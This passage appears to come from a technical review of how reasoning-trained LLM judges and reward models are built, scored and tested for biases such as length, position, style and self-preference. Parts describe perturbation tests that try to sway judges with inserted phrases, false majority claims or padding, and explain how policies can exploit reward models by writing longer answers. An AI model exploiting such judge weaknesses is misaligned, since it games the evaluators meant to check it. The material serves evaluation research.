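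JudgeLRM has the most elaborate reward. Correct formatting earns 1 point. Putting the two scores in the right order earns 2, and the wrong order loses 1.5. An exact match with GPT-4's scores earns another 1, a near match earns 0.6, and a gap between the scores at least as large as GPT-4's earns 0.2 for confidence. If GPT-4 gave two answers an 8 and a 6, a judge that gives the same scores earns 4.2. Scores of 9 and 6 earn 3.8, while scores of 7 and 6 earn 3.6, although each pair has one score that is off by one point, so the reward slightly favours exaggerating the gap. Removing the closeness and confidence terms lowered F1 on PandaLM from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a small bonus for rationales above 120 tokens lowered it from 75.1 to 71.3.

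J1's consistency reward targets position bias. Each training batch contains every pair of answers in both orders, and the judge earns this reward only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer would average 0.5 under a reward for correct verdicts alone, but 0 under the consistency reward. The method works because swapping two answers cannot change which is better. To train against style bias in the same way, a developer needs versions of an answer that differ only in style.

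### Where the gains appear

RM-R1's best judge has a higher average in the table than the best scalar model only because of RM-Bench, where it scored 13.0 points higher (83.9% to 70.9%). It scored 4.2 points lower on RewardBench and 0.7 lower on RMB, a benchmark of everyday requests. On RM-Bench, it reached 91.8% in maths and 74.1% in code, compared with 73% and 63% for the previous best models.

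J1's results are similar. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter judge's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on the half of PPE with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on the half with human votes. The smaller judge started much lower and gained about four points on each half.

The human votes compare answers from 20 models, so they bear more directly on model preference than most benchmarks do. DeepSeek's own scalar reward model scored 68.3% on them, ahead of both J1 and DeepSeek-GRM. A higher score doesn't show less bias, because voters also like long, well-formatted answers, and a judge can raise its score by sharing their tastes. But the results give little sign that reinforcement learning on judging brings a large judge closer to human preference.

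A strong result on one benchmark also may not carry over to others. In Chen, Li and colleagues' comparison, JudgeLRM averaged 64.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while their own judge of about the same size, trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct, averaged 73.9%. The starting model matters too, and a model that is good at solving problems is not automatically good at judging everyday answers. At seven billion parameters, the version of their judge trained from a general reasoning model scored higher on RM-Bench than the one trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct (72.4% to 70.2%) but much lower on RMB (55.1% to 66.4%). At 32 billion, the two versions' averages were nearly equal.

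### Keeping the Bradley-Terry structure

Feng and colleagues argue that treating judgment purely as text generation discards a useful part of the older scalar models. Their method, Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning (DWRL), has the judge write a critique of one answer and then asks it whether the answer is good. The probability of "Yes" is the score. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the average scores of the preferred and rejected answers over several critiques, the Bradley-Terry probability of the label is

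$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}.$$

Training raises this probability using two weights. The first is $p^-/(p^+ + p^-)$, the probability that the judge gives to the wrong order, so pairs that the judge already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect. The second is based on a comparison of critiques of the same answer. Suppose four critiques of the preferred answer lead to "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Their shares of the total are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. DWRL subtracts the equal share of 0.25, which leaves advantages of +0.20, +0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. DWRL reverses the signs for the rejected answer, so critiques that lead to a confident "Yes" become less likely.

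The table gives accuracy in per cent for judges trained from the same seven-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with 0/1 pairwise reward | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| RM-R1, as released | 62.7 | 52.2 | 55.0 |
| DWRL | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |

Feng and colleagues also found that judges trained with GRPO did substantially worse than a plain Bradley-Terry model with no written reasoning. In the RM-R1 results, by contrast, reasoning judges beat scalar models, and the test sets may explain part of the difference. The GRPO judges had no preliminary fine-tuning and sometimes failed to produce a readable verdict, but the released RM-R1 judge, which had both preliminary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, did no better. DWRL had a modest advantage over the Bradley-Terry model. With a three-billion-parameter Llama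 model, it led by 1.3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on instruction following and 4.4 on maths, so reasoning again helped most where answers can be checked.

### Changing what the judge writes

Other projects keep the reward for a correct verdict and change the rationale. Jiao and colleagues think that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and examine none closely. Their Branch-and-Rethink judge works in two turns. It first picks a few of nine fixed criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems. It then rereads the answers with those problems in mind and decides. The fixed criteria make it harder for the judge to cite an answer's layout as a reason. For tasks that depend on accuracy, the judge is also instructed to rank correctness above clarity.

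Jiao and colleagues give a reward of 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for malformed output. Because GRPO compares each attempt with its group's mean, a malformed attempt can lead it to reinforce a wrong verdict in the same group until the judge has learned the format. For example, in a group with rewards of 0, 0, −10 and −100, the mean is −27.5, so the wrong verdict has an advantage of about +0.42. Jiao and colleagues report the best overall results on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

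Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *S2J* that judges misjudged answers to between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they solved correctly when asked directly, depending on the model. Their method, S2J (Solve-to-Judge), requires the judge to write its own solution first, and gives a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. With both rewards, the gap between solving and judging shrank by 16.2%, compared with 6.9% when only the verdict was rewarded.

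Creative writing has no correct solution, so Sun and colleagues use a scalar reward model to score the judge's own attempt and both candidate answers. The judge receives the extra 0.5 if the scalar model ranks the two candidates correctly and the judge's attempt scores closer to the better answer than to the worse one. Even so, if the scalar model scores ornate prose too highly, this reward encourages the judge to write ornate prose and then compare the candidates with it. Accuracy rose by 8.8 points on PPE's checkable pairs and by 3.9 on its human votes.

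In *ReflectRM*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the judge to assess rationales as well as answers. They collect several rationales for the same two answers, match one that led to the correct verdict with one that did not, and have the judge choose the better rationale. These comparisons make up a fifth of the training data. After training, the judge writes eight rationales for each new case, and the program selects the one with the highest confidence, measured on its least certain tokens. The judge compares each of the other seven with the selected rationale, and a vote among the rationales that win these comparisons decides the verdict.

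A four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 72.7% to 76.4%, compared with 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers alone. The extra training data explain only part of the gain. On RewardBench and RMB, adding 3,400 rationale comparisons gave an average of 80.3%, compared with 79.1% for the same number of ordinary pairs.

Qin and colleagues also report a 10.2-point improvement on position bias over leading generative reward models. *ReflectRM* counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the preferred answer in both orders. A judge can therefore score higher by becoming more accurate as well as by becoming less sensitive to order, and voting over several rationales would help with both. The result is good evidence that the verdicts are more reliable, but it doesn't show that position bias itself fell.

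Assessing the rationales also does not remove a bias in the labels, because a rationale is treated as better in the training data when its verdict matches the label. If a padded email is labelled as the better one, a rationale that rejects it for its padding becomes the bad example.

### How a tilt in the labels becomes a rule

Suppose labellers favour the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If a judge picks the longer one with probability $q$, its expected reward on these pairs is

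$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

Suppose labellers choose the longer answer with probability $q = 0.7$, and length is the only clue to the label. A judge that chooses at random gets an average reward of 0.5, and one that chooses the longer answer as often as the labellers do gets 0.58. The judge that maximises its reward chooses the longer answer every time, which gets 0.7, so it favours length more consistently than the labellers did.

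GRPO pushes the judge toward the longer answer at every stage. In a large group of attempts, the average advantage of choosing the longer answer is $0.4\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, where $q$ is the probability that the judge chooses it. This is 0.4 when the judge chooses at random and 0.13 when it already picks the longer answer 90% of the time. The advantage shrinks as $q$ rises but stays positive until $q$ reaches 1. The penalty for drifting from the reference copy can stop this shift earlier, and Liu, Wang and colleagues used a larger penalty for DeepSeek-GRM partly to avoid severe biases. But the penalty also keeps the judge close to any bias it started with.

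Scores preserve the size of labellers' bias better than choices do. Under a squared-error reward, the best score for an answer is the average of its labels, so if labellers give long answers half a point too much, the judge learns to do the same. If labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model learns a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ between them. DWRL also trains toward that 70% probability. In all these cases, a policy can still get a higher reward by writing longer answers. With the 0/1 pairwise reward, though, the judge learns to choose the longest of several equally good drafts every time, so a win rate based on its choices would turn a 70% tendency into a certainty.

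Most training data also contain pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and always choosing the longer answer there would lower the judge's reward. If a fifth of the pairs contain equally good answers, always choosing the longer one in that fifth adds only four points to overall accuracy. The judge does best if it treats length as one piece of evidence. Suppose it reads two emails and estimates a 60% chance that labellers preferred the shorter one. Suppose also that the labellers' preference for length is as strong here as it is between equally good answers, and independent of what the judge found. The odds for the shorter email are $1.5 \times 3/7 \approx 0.64$, so the judge should still pick the longer one. If its estimate is 80%, the odds are $4 \times 3/7 \approx 1.7$, and it should pick the shorter one.

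The best reason to expect less bias from a judge trained to reason is that if it finds real differences between answers, it has less need to rely on their length. This benefit ends when the answers are equally good or the difference is a matter of taste, because more reasoning then gives the judge nothing that predicts the label better than length does.

In the comparison runs in *ReflectRM*, ordinary reinforcement learning on human preference pairs improved agreement with PPE's human votes for both model sizes, by 2.4 and 1.6 points. Results were mixed on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can disregard style. The smaller model's score rose from 75.4% to 76.5%, while the larger model's fell from 78.5% to 77.4%. These changes are small, but they don't support the idea that judges reliably become harder to distract when they learn to match preference labels.

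### What checkable tasks can and cannot supply

When a program labels answers by checking whether they are correct, the labels don't depend on a labeller's tastes. A wrong maths answer is never labelled as the preferred one, however well it is explained or formatted. If correct answers don't tend to be longer than wrong ones, a judge that always chooses the longer answer earns an average reward of about 0.5 at most, no better than guessing, so training doesn't reinforce that habit.

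But the program checks only the result, so right and wrong answers can still differ in other ways. For their knowledge questions, Sun and colleagues collected answers from two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and used the correct answers as the preferred ones. The larger model is presumably correct more often, so a judge could get some of its reward by recognising that model's style. It could then learn to prefer that model's answers even though every label is correct.

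Checkable pairs also leave out comparisons between two good answers, which open-ended tasks most often require. Two correct solutions get no label, so the judge never learns how much a clearer explanation should count or when extra detail becomes padding. Whitehouse and colleagues alter requests to extend easily produced labels to ordinary conversation, but their data mainly trains the judge to detect answers that don't fit the request. Two drafts of the landlord email may both fit the request well and differ only in length and tone.

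For such pairs, the label has to come from people or another model. Sun and colleagues use a public dataset that keeps only comparisons on which several annotators agreed. This filter removes much of the random disagreement, but it keeps any preference the annotators all share, such as a liking for bold headings, and makes the labels look more certain.

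## Separating bias from quality, and the test behind the claim

A judge that usually prefers one model's answers may be right, because that model may write better answers. Suppose models A and B each draft the boiler email for many users, and a judge picks A's draft 70% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, the judge's preference is the sum of two differences:

$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85 = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B)$$

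Here $q$ is the quality of a model's answers and $b$ is the judge's bias for or against that model. A judge could pick A 70% of the time because A is clearly better, or because the judge favors A when the two models are equally good. More verdicts from the same judge make the 0.85 more precise but don't show how much of it is $q$ and how much is $b$. To separate them, researchers either measure quality with something other than the judge or run an experiment in which quality cannot change.

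### Comparing the judge with an outside reference

The outside reference can be human votes, a stronger "gold" judge, or a program that checks answers. Human votes cover the widest range of requests. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used five judges from three companies to re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that each already had a user's vote. The answers came from nine models, and every judge saw each pair in both orders.

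The table gives two measures of agreement with the votes. Cohen's $\kappa$ measures agreement on individual comparisons, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the judge's ranking of the nine models with the voters' ranking, and is 1 when the two are identical. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which swapping the order of the answers left the verdict unchanged.

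| Judge | $\kappa$ | $\tau$ | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 85.8% |

All five judges often disagreed with individual voters, but two of them ranked the models almost as the voters did. Collecting many comparisons partly cancels out random disagreements but not a steady bias toward one model. On 16 of the 23 model pairs where humans clearly preferred one model, Luna's verdicts did not reliably identify that model at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

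Haiku and Flash-Lite, both cheap models, agreed with the Arena votes more closely than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. Han and Kim point out that this makes the two cheap models' preferences closer to the voters' but does not show that their verdicts are more correct.

A gold judge removes the need to collect votes. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gold judgments to measure quality when testing whether a model overrates its own answers. This method misses any bias that the two judges share. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of 23 model pairs, and both were wrong about the same remaining pair. If either had served as the gold judge for the other, that error would have gone unnoticed.

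Shared bias may be more common on single comparisons. When the three cheaper judges all named a winner, all three rejected the voter's choice in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the voter were independent. But an odd vote also makes every good judge disagree with the voter, and Han and Kim had only one vote per comparison, so they could not separate the two explanations.

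For some tasks, a program can serve as the reference by checking whether answers are correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use maths and code problems to test whether models are wrong when they prefer their own answers. They attribute much of stronger models' self-preference to their answers being better. Like checkable training data, this method doesn't cover open-ended requests such as the boiler email.

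An outside reference can also correct a judge's results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests this on Arena data with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Its method uses human votes on a tenth of the comparisons to adjust the judge's win rates on the rest. The corrected rates are closer to the voters' own, so they also reflect any biases the voters have.

### Editing an answer, or only what surrounds it

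An experimenter can instead try to hold quality fixed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test for style bias in which the experimenter rewrites both answers so that the worse one is more polished. For some other biases, the experimenter changes only the context, not the answers. One version inserts the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two answers, and another adds a statement that most people prefer the worse answer.

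*RATE* (2024), a method for explaining reward models, treats rewrites as imperfect counterfactuals because a rewrite can also change an answer's quality. Comparing a short rewrite with a long one reduces this problem, since any incidental fixes by the rewriting model are likely to affect both.

Even a perfect edit tests only the features someone thought to change, so it can miss subtler wording patterns that cause model preference bias.

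Swapping the order of two answers is a clean test for position bias, but it doesn't test for other biases. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass. In Han and Kim's results, Opus was the most consistent judge under swapping, but its ranking of the models matched the voters' ranking less closely than Haiku's did.

If a judge changes its verdict when an experimenter changes the author's name, the result is harder to interpret, because a name can be evidence. If one model's answers are usually more accurate, a judge that cannot check a claim has some reason to trust that model's answer. A statement about what most people prefer can also be evidence.

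### Mismatch Degree

Zhu and colleagues scored answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions with five scalar reward models. Average scores generally rose with a model's Arena rating, but some models scored far higher than their ratings predicted. These models had undergone preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, small preference-optimized models, mostly with about seven billion parameters, ranked near the top. They conclude that reward models overvalue a class of models, probably because those models share training methods or datasets.

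Mismatch Degree (MD) measures the size of the error for a pair of models. Arena ratings imply an expected win rate. If model $O$ has rating $E_O$ and the reference model $R$ has rating $E_R$, then

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_R - E_O)/400}}.$$

With $\hat{P}(O)$ as the win rate according to the judge,

$$\text{MD} = \frac{|\hat{P}(O) - P(O)|}{\max(P(O),\,1 - P(O))}.$$

The denominator is the largest error possible for that pair, so MD runs from 0 to 1.

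Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO had a rating of 1,216 and GPT-4o-mini had 1,272, so voters should prefer the Gemma model about 42% of the time. The scalar model Skywork-Reward has an MD of 0.639 on this pair, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79%. The other four reward models have MDs of 0.554, 0.528, 0.508 and 0.162.

MD varies widely with the type of request. For Skywork-Reward, it ranged from 0.322 on maths and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions. Part of this range may reflect real differences in quality, because a model's overall rating may not match its strength on each type of request.

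### The probe of generative judges

Zhu and colleagues' claim about reasoning models comes from an appendix to their paper. They had DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO answer the same 1,000 prompts. They then shuffled the order of the answers and gave the pairs to six judges.

| Judge | How it learned | DeepSeek-V3 wins | Gemma wins | DeepSeek-V3's share | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on preference pairs | 338 | 662 | 33.8% | 0.525 |
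| Llama-3.1-8B | General training | 500 | 499 | 50.1% | 0.296 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Reinforcement learning on judging | 563 | 432 | 56.6% | 0.204 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 570 | 365 | 61.0% | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning on general reasoning | 783 | 213 | 78.6% | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | 762 | 233 | 76.6% | 0.07 |

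Zhu and colleagues don't state the expected win rate, but the table implies it. Let $p$ be DeepSeek-V3's expected share and $w$ its share according to a judge. When $w$ is below $p$, MD equals $1 - w/p$, so

$$p = \frac{w}{1 - \text{MD}}.$$

For Skywork-Critic this gives $0.338/0.475 \approx 0.71$. When $w$ is above $p$, the denominator becomes $1 + \text{MD}$, and DeepSeek-R1's row gives $0.786/1.104 \approx 0.71$. All six rows give values between 0.711 and 0.716. Voters should therefore prefer DeepSeek-V3 about 71% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 156 rating points.

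The sampling error is easy to estimate. With 1,000 verdicts and a true share of 0.71, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{1000}} \approx 0.014.$$

The 95% interval is therefore about ±2.8 percentage points, or ±0.04 in MD. The difference between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance. The difference in MD between DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled seven-billion-parameter version could also easily be due to chance, although their win rates are far apart, on opposite sides of 71%.

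JudgeLRM's deficit against the distilled model is borderline. The two shares differ by 4.4 points, and the margin of error is about the same size. The distilled model also has no recorded winner for 65 pairs, and if all 65 had gone to the Gemma model, the two judges would be almost level.

MD also combines bias with inaccuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's split of 500 to 499 is what random guessing would produce, and random guessing has an MD of 0.297. A judge that always picked the first answer would get about the same value, because the answers are shuffled and which one comes first is random.

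Suppose a judge agrees with the voter with probability $a$, whichever model the voter preferred. DeepSeek-V3's share is then

$$w = 0.711a + 0.289(1 - a) = 0.289 + 0.422a.$$

Without any preference for the Gemma model, JudgeLRM would need an accuracy of 66% to produce its 56.6%, and the distilled model would need 76% to produce its 61.0%. Ordinary errors could therefore account for both results. Skywork-Critic would need an accuracy of 12% to produce its 33.8%, so errors alone cannot explain that result. Skywork-Critic is the only one of the six judges that clearly favours the Gemma model.

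Tests of self-preference have the same weakness. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing measures do not separate ability from bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) report a confound whose removal could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

A low MD can also be misleading. A program that ignored the answers and picked DeepSeek-V3 at random 71% of the time would have an MD of zero but agree with only 59% of individual votes.

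### Which win rate should the judges match?

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B chose DeepSeek-V3 more often than the ratings predict, by 7.5 and 5.5 points. Both gaps exceed the sampling error. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as near-perfect alignment with human preferences, but MD makes it look better than another measure might, because the maximum MD is lower for a judge that chooses DeepSeek-V3 too often than for one that chooses it too rarely. With an expected share of 0.71, a judge that always chose DeepSeek-V3 would have an MD of 0.41, while one that never chose it would have an MD of 1.

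However, the excess may come from how draws are handled rather than from bias. Arena voters can declare a draw, which the ratings count as half a win for each model, while the judges in the probe nearly always named a winner. This difference could have a substantial effect on the excess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions how arena ratings interpret draws.

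In a smaller arena, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people compared ten models that AI agents had trained. In the first round, 22% of the accepted votes were ties or "both are bad". If draws were as common between DeepSeek-V3 and the Gemma model, DeepSeek-V3's expected share of 71% would be 60% wins plus half of the 22% draws. It would lose the remaining 18%, so it would win 77% of the votes that named a winner. Both reasoning models match that figure closely.

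DeepSeek-V3's rating is also uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues don't report it or say which version of the model they used. A copy of an early-2025 Arena leaderboard on Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V3 at 1,318 and the Gemma model at 1,216, a gap of 102 points that implies an expected share of 64%. A later, stronger version of DeepSeek-V3 could account for the difference. Recalculating MD from the same verdicts shows that the choice of rating changes the result considerably.

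| Judge | Expected share 64% | Expected share 71%, as published | Expected share 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.525 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.296 | 0.35 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 0.12 | 0.204 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.22 | 0.104 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

With the 77% figure, the two reasoning models are almost exactly right. With the 64% figure, DeepSeek-R1 does no better than a coin flip, and the distilled model comes closest to the voters. Only Skywork-Critic's last-place ranking holds at both figures.

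Voters also make mistakes. If DeepSeek-V3 gave the better answer to 80% of the prompts and voters recognised the better answer 85% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 would win 71% of the votes. A perfect judge would choose it 80% of the time and have an MD of about 0.13. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that some earlier work on self-preference wrongly assumes human and model ratings follow the same distribution.

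### What the probe can show about reinforcement learning

The evidence for reinforcement learning comes from one pair of models, and the judges differ greatly in size. DeepSeek-R1 has hundreds of billions of parameters, while the others have seven or eight billion. A larger model may simply recognise more of the Gemma model's mistakes.

The training histories also fit the claim poorly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers made Qwen3-8B by distillation. They first trained it on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, then had it write its own answers and trained it to bring its token probabilities closer to a larger model's. Qwen3-8B, the judge with the lowest MD, therefore got any benefit of reinforcement learning indirectly, through the larger models.

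JudgeLRM, which was trained to judge with reinforcement learning, has a higher MD than both distilled models, perhaps partly because it learned from GPT-4 scores.

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, so family preference could be part of why DeepSeek-R1 chose DeepSeek-V3 so often. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B, which comes from another company, chose DeepSeek-V3 almost as often.

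The table's closest thing to a controlled comparison is for ordinary fine-tuning. Skywork-Critic is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on preference pairs, and DeepSeek-V3's share fell from 50% with the original model as judge to 34% with Skywork-Critic. This suggests that preference data can create a strong bias toward the Gemma model. The probe has no such before-and-after comparison for reinforcement learning.

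Qwen3-8B would have made it easy to test the effect of reasoning at the time of use, since its developers trained it to answer both with and without written reasoning. Running it both ways on the same 1,000 pairs would have kept the size, base model and training constant. Repeating this over many pairs of models would show whether reasoning reduces favouritism in general or only helps judges identify DeepSeek-V3 as better than one small rival.

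### Votes reward style too

A judge can match human votes by sharing voters' taste for style, so the strength of that taste matters. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, found that controlling for length and markdown changed the ranking. According to Huang and colleagues, the Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025.

The adjustment adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

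$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\ln 10\,(r_A - r_B) + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $r$ is a model's rating divided by 400, apart from a constant. The vector $z$ contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. For each feature $f$, the difference is $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by 0.5. These differences are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the fit then estimates the weights $\gamma$ and the ratings together from the votes.

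The Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was 0.249. At that weight, if two models are equally good, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. Huang and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.394 in the second round of their arena, which raises the chance to 60%. In their first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. NVIDIA's own model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 without style control, but only by 1,095 to 1,094 with it.

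A preference for longer answers may be partly justified, because better models may write longer answers and longer answers may contain more useful information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) partly accounts for differences between models by comparing two answers from the same model. People still tended to prefer the longer one, though the association was weaker than in comparisons between models. The longer answers may still have been more useful. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes in a French arena, notes that the Arena's adjustment could not establish whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

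One of Huang and colleagues' models shows how hard it is to separate better answers from longer ones. An agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retrained the model after seeing users' votes, and its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its style-controlled rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below. The longer answers may well have been more useful, since 61 tokens is very short for many requests. But style control assumes a simple relationship between length and votes, and may have removed too little of length's effect.

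The result also depends on which features the adjustment includes. When LMArena added tone and emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Style control makes little difference to the ranks of the two models in Zhu and colleagues' probe. In the early-2025 leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3 ranks 13th with or without it, and the Gemma model moves only from 66th to 62nd. Voters' preference for length and markdown therefore explains little of DeepSeek-V3's lead over the Gemma model, though the adjustment could miss subtler features of style.

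More seriously, a judge can move closer to the votes while becoming worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Skywork-Reward directly on a public set of Arena votes. Its MD for the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.639 to 0.459, and its average accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 69.9% to 60.4%.

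## Whether reasoning protects judges from length, formatting and the look of an argument

Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can switch a judge's reasoning on and off without changing its weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their study comes closest to a controlled test of whether reasoning before a verdict reduces bias.

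### The same model with reasoning on and off

Each version judged RewardBench's pairs in both orders, using the same prompt with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the largest version's average accuracy from 79.1% to 89.7% and took 1.8 times as much computation. Most of the gain came from maths and code, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and from "Chat Hard", a set of pairs with subtle differences, where it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On ordinary chat it rose only from 95.1% to 96.1%. The smallest version stayed below 50% on Chat Hard even with reasoning, so a judge also needs a certain level of ability.

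To test for bias, Jayarao and colleagues made one change to each of 1,000 RewardBench pairs and measured how often the four-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict.

| Change | Same verdict, reasoning off | Same verdict, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.36% | 91.27% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.55% | 91.77% |
| Naming an author: Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.20% | 93.24% |
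| Giving one assistant a demographic identity | 87.80% | 93.19% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.19% | 93.76% |
| Padding the rejected answer | 73.86% | 83.48% |

The judge was more consistent with reasoning in every row, but the gain was smallest for author names. Nearly all of that gain came from maths and code, where consistency rose from 86.5% to 96.6%. Consistency fell slightly on ordinary chat, from 97.7% to 96.9%, and fell on Chat Hard from 85.7% to 83.7%. These falls are too small to show that reasoning makes author names more influential, but there is also no sign that it protects the judge from their influence in conversation.

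Jayarao and colleagues do not report how often the verdict changes when the same judgment is repeated. A rough substitute is how often it changes after the irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter. Without reasoning, the judge changed its verdict more often after this sentence than after an author's name, so the names may have had little effect even without reasoning.

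The same comparison suggests that reasoning gave some protection against padding itself. Without reasoning, consistency on Chat Hard was 24.7 points lower after padding than after the irrelevant sentence. With reasoning, it was 17.2 points lower. On maths and code, padding lowered consistency no more than the irrelevant sentence did when reasoning was off, so the gain from reasoning there probably reflects steadier verdicts in general. The comparison is approximate because the padding test used a subset of the pairs.

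That subset contained only questions with checkable answers, and Jayarao and colleagues padded only the wrong answer. If a user asks for 17 × 24, a judge that does the multiplication will choose a plain "408" over a long explanation that arrives at 418. That choice shows that the judge can multiply, but not which of two good drafts of the boiler email it would prefer if one were padded.

The results also don't show how training a model to reason affects its bias. The Qwen developers had already trained the model to reason, and both modes use the resulting weights, so any bias that this training added or removed could appear in both columns of the table.

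### What RM-Bench scores imply about style

Wu and colleagues' judge averaged 80.3% on RM-Bench with quick verdicts and 88.2% when it always reasoned. These averages imply a lower limit on its hard score, which is its accuracy when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The hard score covers three of the nine comparisons that RM-Bench makes for each pair of answers. Even if the reasoning judge got all the others right, its accuracy on these three would have to be at least

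$$3 \times 88.2\% - 200\% = 64.6\%.$$

Skywork-Reward, a scalar model, scored 46.6% on these comparisons. The best RM-R1 judge averaged 83.9%, which implies a hard score of at least 51.7%. Both reasoning judges are therefore better than this older scalar model at rejecting a wrong answer with an attractive style. Wu and colleagues' quick verdicts could have scored as low as 40.9% on the hard comparisons, so the averages are not enough to determine how much reasoning itself improved the hard score.

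In RM-Bench, as in the padding test, one answer is always worse for a reason other than style, so the benchmark does not test how a judge chooses between answers that differ only in style.

### Majority opinion, authority and irrelevant remarks

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared general reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families. It paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o was a fifth judge. The judges chose between answers in four preference datasets and answered multiple-choice questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology.

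One test included the false statement that most people favoured the wrong answer. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy on the preference datasets, in percentage points.

| Judge | Emerton | Orca | Python | Truthy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −45 | −36 | −30 | −19 | −32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −36 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −56 | −32 | −30 | −28 | −36.5 |
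| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled from R1 | −44 | −35 | −12 | −20 | −27.8 |
| GPT-4o | −11 | −7 | −7 | −4 | −7.3 |

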